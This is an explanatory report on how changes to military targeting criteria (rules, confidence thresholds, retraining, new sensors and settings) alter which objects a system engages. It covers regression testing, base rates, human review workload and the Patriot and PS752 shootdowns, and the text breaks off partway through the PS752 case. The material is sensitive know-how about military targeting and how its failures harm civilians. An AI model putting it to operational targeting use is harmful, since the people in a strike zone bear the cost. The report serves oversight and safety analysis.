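# Regression testing and oversight when military AI targeting criteria are modified

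## Targeting criteria and the ways they are changed

Targeting criteria are the rules, thresholds, data and trained models that a military system uses to classify objects as targets. Some of these systems fire weapons themselves, while others propose targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Armed forces change the criteria often, because enemies disguise their equipment and units move to places where things look different. A change made for one purpose can also alter how the system treats objects nobody had in mind, such as buses or ambulances. Regression testing, a practice from software engineering, is one way to look for such side effects. Other safeguards include legal review, approval by senior officials and record-keeping. How much of each safeguard a given change needs is still an open question.

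### The forms that criteria take

The simplest criteria are written rules about something a sensor can measure. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes two old examples. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, detects targets using parameters its controller specifies. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to dive onto), compares the radar emissions it receives with a library of known hostile signatures. Criteria can also use speed, direction, shape and heat, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025.

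Developers train an image recogniser by showing a model many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers agree with the labels, so nobody writes down the rule it applies. The trained model gives each new picture a score for a category such as "tank", and a threshold turns the score into a decision. With the threshold at 0.80, the system treats an object that scores 0.83 as a tank and passes over one that scores 0.78. The best-known platform that uses such recognisers is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes models trained on millions of labelled images and a display with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones.

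Target databases also act as criteria, since an object can become a target by being on a list. In the American planning sequence that Defense One (2026) describes, intelligence staff enter potential targets in a database, which can hold thousands of them, and keep separate lists of places that forces must not attack, such as schools.

Language models are the newest form that targeting criteria take and the hardest to pin down. Some of the criteria are in prompts, the written instructions that users or developers give to a model. Maven helps to process about 6 million pages of text a day, according to a Pentagon figure in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), and a language model lets users question the system in ordinary words (Al-Monitor, 2026). During the 2026 war against Iran, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them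 by importance, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. That reporting describes Maven as a whole, so it does not establish how much the language model contributed. Still, a summary that leaves out one line about a clinic can affect what people later consider.

### Target profiles

The sensor-driven criteria all use a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that a system treats as a target. *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British non-profit Article 36 (not the treaty article of the same name), develops the idea, starting with the landmine. A common anti-personnel mine explodes when a weight of more than 10 kg presses on it. It is designed for enemy soldiers, but a child, a goat or a car also meets that condition. An anti-vehicle mine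 that needs more than 150 kg has a narrower profile because fewer things press that hard, but a school bus would still set it off.

Moyes draws this as two overlapping circles, one for the things people intend to attack and the other for things that fit the profile. Intended targets outside the profile escape, and the system hits unintended objects inside it without distinguishing them from intended targets. A very narrow profile tends to let more intended targets escape, while a crude one puts more unintended objects at risk and needs tighter limits on where and when the weapon operates.

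Moyes gave an example in 2019 that bears directly on testing. Suppose a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines in general. If testers try it only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, their claim is false, because they never checked what else fits the profile. Trained recognisers make this problem worse, because it may be impossible to say which features of an image produce the score, and the objects that set off a false alarm may look nothing like a target to a person. The ICRC still has the same concern about systems whose workings are opaque to their users.

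What a weapon will hit depends on both the profile and the objects present. Here, "engagement set" means all the objects that a system would attack or nominate in a given setting under given criteria. In an empty desert, the engagement set for the engine-heat profile might contain only tanks, while on a main road it might also include delivery vans. If the weapon strikes a van that neither the commander nor the operator intended to target, that is an unintended engagement.

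### From a pool of candidates to an attack

There are usually many steps between a sensor reading and an attack. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that militaries select targets through a process in which staff start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it by applying one set of criteria after another. At NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, first defines which kinds of target may enter the process. Intelligence staff locate and describe candidates and put those that meet the standard on a Candidate Target List. Reviewers check the intelligence and assess whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would fit the rules of engagement. Their answers determine whether the candidate goes on the Joint Target List, the Restricted Target List or the No-Strike List. Planners then match weapons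 to targets, weigh the expected civilian harm and rank the remaining targets. Even after approval, the crew carrying out the attack must positively identify the object as the one on the list. For targets that turn up at short notice, staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally.

Where a criterion sits in this sequence affects how much damage a bad change to it can do. If a recogniser used at the start begins to propose farm lorries, several later checks may remove them, but no later check restores a candidate that was never proposed. Autonomous weapons apply their criteria near the end. With a weapon like the Harpy, people fix the category of target beforehand, the weapon searches an area, and a match counts as both validation and approval. No further check can catch a mistake unless a human supervisor is watching and can intervene in time.

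### What a person still decides

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. That person decides what kind of thing to attack and in what area, but does not know which individual object the weapon will strike or exactly when. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas Sari excludes them because a mine does not choose between candidates. Both kinds of device have a target profile, so the problem of a changed profile arises under either definition.

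A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who decide whether to attack. Maven is one such system, and Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets, but how much they really decide varies. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how Maven's recogniser detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were labourers driving home from an olive press; the US military rejected his claim. The commander made the decision, so Maven was serving as decision support, but on Shabibi's account its detection brought the vehicle to his attention.

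The director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. If 20 people divided the checking among themselves, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Actual use has been slower than this capacity. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

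### Six kinds of change

People can change targeting criteria in at least five ways, and in a sixth case the software stays the same while its surroundings change.

Editing a rule means altering a stated condition, such as a minimum speed, a signature in the Harpy's library or a sentence in a prompt. Who may do this depends on the rule. Governments decide which classes of target NATO forces may consider, the manufacturer or a military programme office is more likely to control a signature library, and an operator may set some parameters at the console. The edit can take minutes. Article 36 does not object to different profiles for different missions, as long as the responsible authority has approved each one for that system and the commander understands it.

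Changing a threshold is even quicker. C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) reports that Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then deputy chief of Project Maven, described a sliding control for the recogniser's confidence at a conference that year. One operator might want to see only detections at 80 per cent or higher, while another might lower the setting to 20 per cent to get hits that a person would not normally notice. Floyd's account does not suggest that anyone else had to agree to the change. At the time, the system helped people analyse drone video, so this freedom is easier to accept than it would be in a weapon.

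Intelligence staff supply new database entries. Each entry goes through the NATO steps above in planned operations, or a shortened version of them in urgent cases. An entry usually concerns one object, so a mistake in it endangers one place, while a mistake in a recogniser can affect every object that looks a certain way.

Retraining changes the model itself, using new examples. Floyd described the process in Maven's early days. An analyst who saw the software label a palm tree as a person pressed a button marked "train AI", which saved the video frames before and after the error. Labellers, some of them airmen waiting for their security clearances, corrected the frames. The developer then retrained the model, and the new version went back to the field in about a day, sometimes less. At US Africa Command the team did this six times in five days. These are an official's claims about his own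 programme, and C4ISRNET does not report what tests, if any, each version went through before release. That speed does not seem to have become normal. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, argued that users must be able to label new data and have a model retrained on it, because an enemy can answer a six-month update with a new disguise the next day. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports her remarks. Her six-month figure was an illustration, not a measurement, but she would be unlikely to choose it if everybody could already retrain in a day.

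Replacing a whole model is a decision for an organisation's top leadership, and it takes months. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic, whose language model Claude was part of Maven, after a dispute over whether the company's policies could constrain autonomous weapons and surveillance. Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of its software, according to one source in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, which also mentions the many prompts and workflows that depended on Anthropic's product. In September the Pentagon was still moving its classified work off Anthropic, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By mid-October, a little over seven months after the order, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam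 Sankar, claimed that the replacement had already happened with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. "No operational impact" may mean only that the service never stopped, and not that the new model gives the same answers as the old one.

Finally, the setting can change. Floyd conceded that a model trained on one region "maybe makes a few silly mistakes at first" in another. A commander who moves a unit, or sends the same munition over a town instead of open country, changes the engagement set just as a programmer does, but may not think of the move as a change to the criteria. The version number stays the same, so a procedure that requires tests only for new releases will miss the change.

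These descriptions don't cover a system that rewrites its own profile while in use, because no person makes the change. The advocacy group Article 36 wants such weapons banned, and the ICRC says they may be inherently indiscriminate.

### Tyres on tanks

One example that combines several of these changes comes from a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and engineers. Two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe it in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and a recogniser trained on pictures of ordinary tanks now misses them, so developers update it. McKee and Colclough think armies will sometimes need such updates within hours, and they ask when an update requires a new legal review.

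Russia used this tactic in 2023, when it covered bombers at its Engels-2 air base with tyres. Moore confirmed that the purpose was to confuse image-matching seekers, as The War Zone had suspected. Tanks are a harder case than bombers parked on a military airfield because they share roads and villages with civilian vehicles.

In the terms above, the enemy has changed the setting, and some intended targets have dropped out of the target profile. There are several ways to bring them back. If the disguised tanks score about 0.55, an operator could lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50, but this would also let in everything else that scores between those two values. Intelligence staff could enter the tanks' known positions in a database, which works until the tanks move. The answer given at the symposium was a software update, most naturally done by retraining on photographs of tanks with tyres.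 The retrained recogniser may well find the tanks, but it may also start giving high scores to a lorry carrying old tyres, which a test on tanks would not reveal.

Software engineers call such a fault a regression, which means that the new version gets something wrong that the old version got right. Suppose a programmer at an online shop corrects the sales tax on foreign orders. The correction works, but orders paid with a gift voucher, which were right the day before, now show the wrong total. To catch this, programmers run a regression test after every change, in which they process a file of old orders again and compare the results with the known correct totals. For the tanks, it would mean running the old and new recognisers on the same pictures, including many lorries, buses and undisguised tanks that the old version had handled correctly. A shop's total is either right or wrong, but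 both recognisers will make some mistakes, so comparing them also requires statistics.

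## How a change alters which objects are engaged

Updating a recogniser to find tanks covered in tyres changes its engagement set, the objects it would attack or nominate for attack. Objects the update adds to the set are newly engaged, and objects it removes are newly spared. Either group can contain mistakes. The newly engaged objects should include the disguised tanks, but they might also include a lorry carrying old tyres. Removing a bus that the old version misclassified as a troop carrier is an improvement, but removing an ordinary tank would be a mistake.

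The number of objects nominated is a poor guide to how a change affects which objects are engaged. If the old and new versions each nominate 100 vehicles, but 30 of the new version's vehicles were not on the old version's list, the total stays the same even though those 30 vehicles are newly in danger.

### Changes to written rules

When a criterion is a written rule, people can often work out both groups before anyone uses the new version. For the pressure mines that Article 36 uses as examples, raising the trigger from 10 kg to 150 kg excludes everything that presses with more than 10 kg but no more than 150 kg, and adds nothing new.

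Rules with many conditions are harder to compare by eye, but software can do it. Cedar is a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. In an example from *Cedar* (2024), a rewritten rule stops interns from creating lists. The analysis tool turns the old and new rules into a logical formula and searches for any request that one allows and the other denies. It finds one, because the new rule also stops interns from fetching lists they already own. An extra condition fixes the mistake. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that this kind of comparison covers every possible request, while testing covers only the cases in the test file. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) explains that software can also count the requests that only the old rules or only the new rules allow.

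The same analysis could apply to a targeting rule based on speed or radar frequency, but the result would describe sensor readings rather than objects. Suppose a programmer lowers an air-defence system's speed threshold for threats from 400 to 300 knots. The change adds every aircraft flying between those speeds, but someone still has to find out what kinds of aircraft those are. An article at Just Security notes that airliners often exceed 300 knots, sometimes while flying toward military bases. Sensor error may also add an aircraft flying at 298 knots because the radar measured 301.

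Developers cannot draw up such a list for a retrained image recogniser. Even a grey picture of 128 by 128 pixels contains 16,384 values, and the model combines them in ways that nobody wrote down. Some mathematical methods can prove that two neural networks (the type of model behind most modern recognisers) agree over a range of inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) develops one, but some of its experiments use networks with only two possible outputs, and the method still has limited applicability. Developers face the same difficulty with an edited prompt, because a language model does not apply the prompt's ordinary sentences as fixed conditions. For these systems, developers have to run both versions on a sample of cases and estimate the effect on the rest.

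### Moving a threshold

Retraining can both add and remove objects, but lowering the threshold on an unchanged model can only add them, because anything that scores above 0.80 also scores above 0.50. Developers can't name the added objects in advance, but they can use the system's detection and false-alarm rates to estimate how many will be real targets and how many won't. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it flags.

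In this hypothetical example, a system examines 200 tanks and 9,800 other vehicles. An operator lowers the threshold, which raises the detection rate from 80 to 92 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 1 per cent.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks flagged | 160 | 184 |
| Other vehicles flagged | about 20 | 98 |
| All alarms | about 180 | 282 |
| Share of alarms that are tanks | 89% | 65% |

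The system now finds 24 more tanks, which reduces the number it misses from 40 to 16, but it also flags about 78 more vehicles that are not tanks. Fewer than one in four of the additional alarms are correct, compared with 65 per cent of alarms overall. Missing fewer tanks still benefits the commander, because a missed tank may kill people too.

At the new threshold, 98 of the 282 alarms are false. That is 35 per cent of the alarms but only 1 per cent of the 9,800 other vehicles, which sounds harmless by comparison. The two rates are easy to confuse, and *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), a legal article about this trade-off, calls both the "rate of false positives". Anyone who approves a lower threshold should ask whether a quoted rate is a share of the alarms or of the other vehicles.

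What connects the two figures is the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in words is:

share of alarms that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

In the example, 2 per cent of the vehicles are tanks. If the same system, with the new threshold, moves to a district with 20 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, it flags about 18 tanks and 100 other vehicles, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. At an armoured division's assembly area, where half of the vehicles are tanks, 99 per cent of its alarms are correct, even though the recogniser is equally good at telling tanks from lorries in both places.

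This matters when choosing between versions. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1 per cent of images are synthetic, 57 per cent of the alerts from one single detector would be correct, against 13 per cent for a combination of detectors with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high. This reverses the practical conclusion from an earlier comparison in the same paper. Published evaluations often omit the share of alerts that are correct. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of the tools that American courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report an overall ranking score, but rarely the share of flags that are correct at the threshold in use. A test report that gives only a recogniser's overall accuracy omits the same information.

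### What human review adds

People check a decision-support system's alarms before anyone attacks, which should remove many of the false ones. Wolf uses "detection rate" for the share of false alarms that a reviewer catches. "Catch rate" is clearer here because the machine also has a detection rate.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 70 per cent of false alarms. Under the old threshold, about 20 vehicles that are not tanks reach the reviewers and 6 get through. Under the new one, 98 reach them and 29 get through. That is almost five times as many mistakes, even though the reviewers catch the same share of false alarms as before.

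Reviewers may not be able to maintain their catch rate. The number of alarms has risen 57 per cent, from about 180 to 282. If the reviewers have six hours between them, the average time for each alarm falls from two minutes to 77 seconds. Wolf lists the time available, working hours, training and the understandability of the system as likely influences on how many errors people catch. If the extra workload cuts the catch rate to 50 per cent, 49 of the 98 false alarms would get through, about eight times the original number. Assuming that reviewers approve every real tank, 21 per cent of the approved vehicles would not be tanks, up from about 4 per cent.

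The fall to 50 per cent is an assumption, and only experiments on human reviewers can replace it with a measurement. It could be too pessimistic, because the vehicles that a lower threshold adds have lower scores, and some may look so unlike tanks that a person rejects them at once. But reviewers sometimes trust a machine's proposals too readily, and Wolf points out that they also reject some real targets, which would reduce the gain in tanks.

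Adding staff would only partly solve the problem. With 57 per cent more reviewer hours, reviewers could again spend two minutes on each alarm and might still catch 70 per cent of the false ones, but 29 false alarms would pass. To keep that number at 6, they would have to catch 94 per cent. The person approving a lower threshold therefore needs an estimate of the catch rate under the new workload, because the existence of a human check is not a sufficient reason to approve it.

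### Why retraining for one class can damage another

Retraining can add some objects to those a system engages and remove others at the same time, and these objects may have nothing to do with the purpose of the update. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and it uses many of the same weights for every class. Weights that respond to a long straight tube might help it recognise both gun barrels and cranes. When training adjusts them so that the model can find a gun under a pile of tyres, its scores for crane lorries may also change. Similar-looking classes are at particular risk. *Symbiosis-Inspired Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Object Detection* (2026) illustrates this with a detector that learns microwaves after ovens and confuses the two unless a countermeasure is used.

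The mix of training pictures also affects accuracy. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), models learned to identify African animals in pictures from automatic cameras. Training on unbalanced data generally improved accuracy for common species and reduced it for rare ones, typically by 5 to 10 per cent. If developers add thousands of pictures of disguised tanks and no new ones of ambulances, ambulances become a rarer class in the training data.

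A radar experiment shows that changing the training data for some classes can reduce accuracy on others whose data did not change. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to distinguish 40 models of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can picture the ground at night and through cloud. When all the training images came from a radar looking down at 15 degrees, the network identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles seen at 60 degrees. Shaya then replaced half the images of 30 models with images taken at 60 degrees. The other ten kept the same number of images, all taken at 15 degrees. Accuracy on those ten at 60 degrees fell to 9.0 per cent.

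The network labelled nearly 90 per cent of their images as one of the 30 favoured models, more than the 75 per cent that Shaya calculates for uniform guessing. He attributes this to the network having learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign of those 30 models. The effect was much smaller when the two angles were only 15 degrees apart, with accuracy falling from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent. This is one researcher's preprint about cars, buses and lorries, but developers who retrain on disguised tanks could easily create the same conditions. If all the new pictures come from one drone on one type of road, the model may learn to treat that view as a sign of a tank.

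Incomplete labels can also make a model ignore objects it used to find. Labellers preparing an urgent update may mark only the new class, even in pictures that contain objects the model already knows. Training then treats every unmarked object as background, which *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) calls "background shift". In *STAR-IOD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in satellite and aerial images and use the old model to propose the missing labels, but cluttered scenes make many of its proposals wrong.

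Even with correct labels, a model can lose an old ability because the new pictures never require it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model to detect drones in heat-camera pictures, using three collections in turn. Almost 88 per cent of the drones in the last collection were tiny, and practically none were large. After this final round of ordinary retraining, the detector had lost 90 per cent of its original performance on the first collection. Its ability to find large drones fell to almost nothing within one pass through the new pictures.

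The update hardly changed the weights. The versions before and after scored 0.987 on a similarity measure where 1 means that two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. A developer could therefore truthfully call the update a small adjustment even though the detector had lost its ability to detect large drones. Mixing in 300 older pictures, spread across the different sizes, reduced this loss of detection ability by about half or more, though Nguyen and colleagues ran that test only once and call the result preliminary.

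The usual acceptance test may miss such losses. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) retrained broadly trained detectors for narrow tasks, one of which had 247 labelled pictures and 22 classes. Accuracy on the new task went up. The team then checked 21,861 objects from a public collection, all of types covered by the original training but not named in the new task. The worst-affected detector put a box around 98 per cent of them before retraining and 78 per cent afterwards. Its score for finding and naming them correctly fell much further, from 55.6 to 7.2 out of 100.

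All four detector designs lost coverage of this kind. Among five training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the one with the highest accuracy on the new task had the lowest coverage of everything else. The test pictures for the new task contained none of the affected objects, so no score based on them could have revealed the loss. Similarly, testing a targeting system only on pictures of tanks, however many, cannot show whether its detection of ambulances has changed.

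Whether such a loss endangers anyone depends on what the system does with an object it no longer recognises. An ambulance that the recogniser ignores is not in the engagement set. But the ambulance enters the set if its "ambulance" label had been preventing an attack, or if the recogniser now labels it as a military vehicle. Such mislabelling occurred in Shaya's experiment, where the missing models were given the names of other models.

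Side effects of this size can sometimes be avoided. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (2025) describes a method that weights training examples using estimates of each one's effect on every class. In one experiment with small pictures of ten kinds of object, the method improved selected classes and no other class lost more than 1.29 per cent. Bui and colleagues blended a quarter of the original model back into the retrained one, which recovered coverage in every combination they tried and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. Blending needs no further training, and the team measured its effect with existing labels from a public collection, so it might suit even an urgent update. However, public collections may hold few of the objects found in a particular war zone, and developers would need labelled pictures of those objects to check that blending had restored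 their coverage.

Some individual answers change even when an update has no new purpose. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) finds that models trained on different random draws from the same chemistry data disagree about individual cases. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that these cases typically lie near the boundary between two classes. On a battlefield, they would be lorries that look a little like armoured vehicles.

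### Interactions with sensors and other software

A recogniser is one part of a chain, and changing one part can alter what another does. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes several tasks that people carry out before launching an autonomous weapon, including choosing the criteria, constructing the target profile and setting the confidence level a match must reach. If different teams do these tasks, each can make a change that is reasonable on its own but harmful in combination with the others.

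A threshold has meaning only in relation to the scores a particular model produces. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) demonstrates this with two detectors on simulated data in which 2 per cent of cases were real events. Both thresholds sounded strict, but the detectors scaled their measurements differently before applying them. The first gave false alarms on 36 per cent of ordinary cases and the second on 0.27 per cent, so 5 per cent of the first detector's alarms were correct, compared with 88 per cent of the second's. A team that replaces a recogniser but keeps the old setting of 0.80 may unintentionally change how strict the threshold is in practice.

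New sensors can have a similar effect. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), from a project that included the US Army's research laboratory, lists changes in resolution, lighting and viewing angle among the things that make vehicle detectors perform worse. A sharper camera helps a human analyst, but it can make a detector less accurate because the model was not trained on images like the ones the new camera takes.

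Tracking software, which links detections in successive video frames into one moving object, can hide a small change or enlarge it. For example, a tracker might raise an alarm only after three detections in a row, and the recogniser might mistake a certain lorry for a tank in 10 per cent of frames. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur 0.1 per cent of the time. An update that doubled the error rate to 20 per cent would raise this to 0.8 per cent, eight times as much. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the lorry looks much the same from one frame to the next and so the errors are not independent. Testing the recogniser on single pictures would not show whether the tracker hides or enlarges the change.

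A limit on the number of nominations also links objects to one another. If a display shows analysts only the 100 highest-scoring vehicles, an update that gives high scores to farm lorries will push some tanks off the list, even though the tanks' scores have not changed. Much of the loss that Bui and colleagues measured under their looser standard came from changes in ranking.

A similar problem arises in systems that work with text. Many of them use a retriever, a search component that selects documents for a language model to read. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies what happens when engineers replace one retriever with another, and notes earlier findings that search results can improve on average while getting worse for particular questions. In a targeting system, one of those questions might be whether a building contains a clinic. The new retriever might not give the language model the document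 that mentions the clinic, even though the model and its prompt are unchanged.

### When the setting changes and the software does not

Moving a system to a new location can change its engagement set more than most edits do. In Shaya's experiments, a network trained on radar images from two simple landscapes identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in other images from the same places, but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. This was partly because the network had relied on the ground around the vehicles to identify them. When Shaya covered up everything except a square around the vehicle, in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, but most of the drop remained.

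A new flight path alone can change which objects are engaged, because a pilot who approaches more steeply to avoid air defences changes the angle from which the radar views each vehicle. Networks in the same study scored 57 per cent on average when the nearest angle in their training data was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Shaya proposes comparing the angle of each image with the nearest one in the library for every candidate class, and sending the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This needs no better recogniser, because the viewing angle is already available on the aircraft.

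An object's legal status can change while the sensor readings stay the same. A farmhouse becomes a lawful military objective when soldiers use it as a command post, and normally stops being one when they leave for good, but it may look identical from the air throughout. The ICRC warns that generalised target profiles are poorly suited to cases like this, which depend on details of context. A system that recognises the building perfectly would keep it in the engagement set after the soldiers had gone and a family had moved back in.

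## What four real cases show about rules, settings and target data

In each of these four cases, a rule, a setting or an item of target data appears to have contributed to attacks on the wrong people. None is a clear example of a recognition model that got worse after retraining. The Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 applied rules that were too broad from the start. In 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit destroyed an airliner, and Iran says the crew had moved the unit without realigning it. As far as investigators have established, neither case involved a trained model. Israeli intelligence officers say the army used a trained model in Gaza and often changed its threshold, but the army disputes their account. At Minab in 2026, American planners reportedly relied on old data about a building that had since become a school. It is still not known whether an AI system played any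 part in that attack.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what an RAF board of inquiry found.

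The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria "should have been much tauter" and should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

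The board identified several other contributory factors, so there is no basis for saying that the criteria alone caused the accident. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit display may not have shown. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

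The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave more weight to the friend-or-foe system. It also explained why rare errors mattered so much in this war. Patriot units faced nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With some 60 units watching the sky, batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F-18, or about one for every 20,000 missions. Because real targets were so rare, these losses made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

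No investigator describes a recent edit to the Patriot's criteria that caused the Tornado's loss. In that sense the criterion itself was bad, although the setting had also changed. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, reports that engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the mode seemed to succeed against Iraqi missiles.

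The second loss followed a deliberate change in procedure. After the Tornado accident, units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and hit the F-18 instead, killing its pilot.

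This safeguard changed what the order "ready" meant. With the launcher on standby, that order was the only step left between a false track and a launch, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Testing the launcher setting and the automatic mode separately would have shown both working as designed. Finding the problem required running the whole new procedure with a false track and a crew who weren't expecting one.

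After the F-18's loss, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its own controllers. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but risked letting real threats through, though no more missiles came. Similar limits were still in force in 2017. The Army also added more checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, in line with the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control. Hawley thinks the Army did not go far enough, because it hardly lengthened training and still moved people out of the job before they became proficient.

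It is less clear what happened to the criteria themselves. The Ministry of Defence published five of the British board's 12 recommendations. Those five cover the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, airspace planning and the sharing of the board's findings. They do not include narrowing the criteria, which were part of an American system. One of the five was for British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

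A test could very probably have found the original fault. Testers could have taken recorded flights of friendly aircraft coming in to land, removed the friend-or-foe replies, and run the edited recordings through the classification software. This would have checked what else fitted the profile, as Moyes recommended for engine-heat weapons. It would not strictly have been a regression test, because there is no sign that an earlier version got these cases right.

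Warnings do not always lead to action, however. The Defense Science Board reported that the friend-or-foe system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and it could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley writes that operational tests before the war had produced some of the same kinds of incident. He had warned about reliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

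Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred during operational tests of later Patriot upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Any narrowing of the criteria also needs a test to check that the system still recognises real anti-radiation missiles. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the Army postponed one such flight test of a new software release to 2021 because it had no suitable target. The pandemic then delayed trials of the follow-on release, which were due to include the postponed flight test. DOT&E expected the first of these trials to start in March 2021 instead of June 2020, and a trial with soldiers to follow in March 2022.

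### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at Iraqi bases housing American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied for three days that a missile was responsible, then admitted it and blamed human error.

The setting at issue was the unit's alignment with north. The Tor-M1 is a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles, and it displays an aircraft's direction correctly only if the system has the vehicle's correct heading. In Iran's account, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54 and did not realign it, so its directions were wrong by 105 degrees. An aircraft south-east of the unit, at a bearing of 135 degrees, would have appeared to the operator at 240 degrees, to the south-west. Aircraft from Tehran's airport would therefore have seemed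 to come from the direction of Iraq, where Iran expected an American counter-attack.

Iran's investigators say the unit was on standby until 06:07. About four minutes later the airliner began its take-off run, and the unit fired its first missile shortly before 06:15, according to FlightGlobal. Janes (2020), citing an earlier Iranian document, reports that the crew tried to notify their coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the message never arrived. The centre had cleared the flight, so it might have noticed the error if it had received the message. On Iran's account, the operator fired without the permission he needed.

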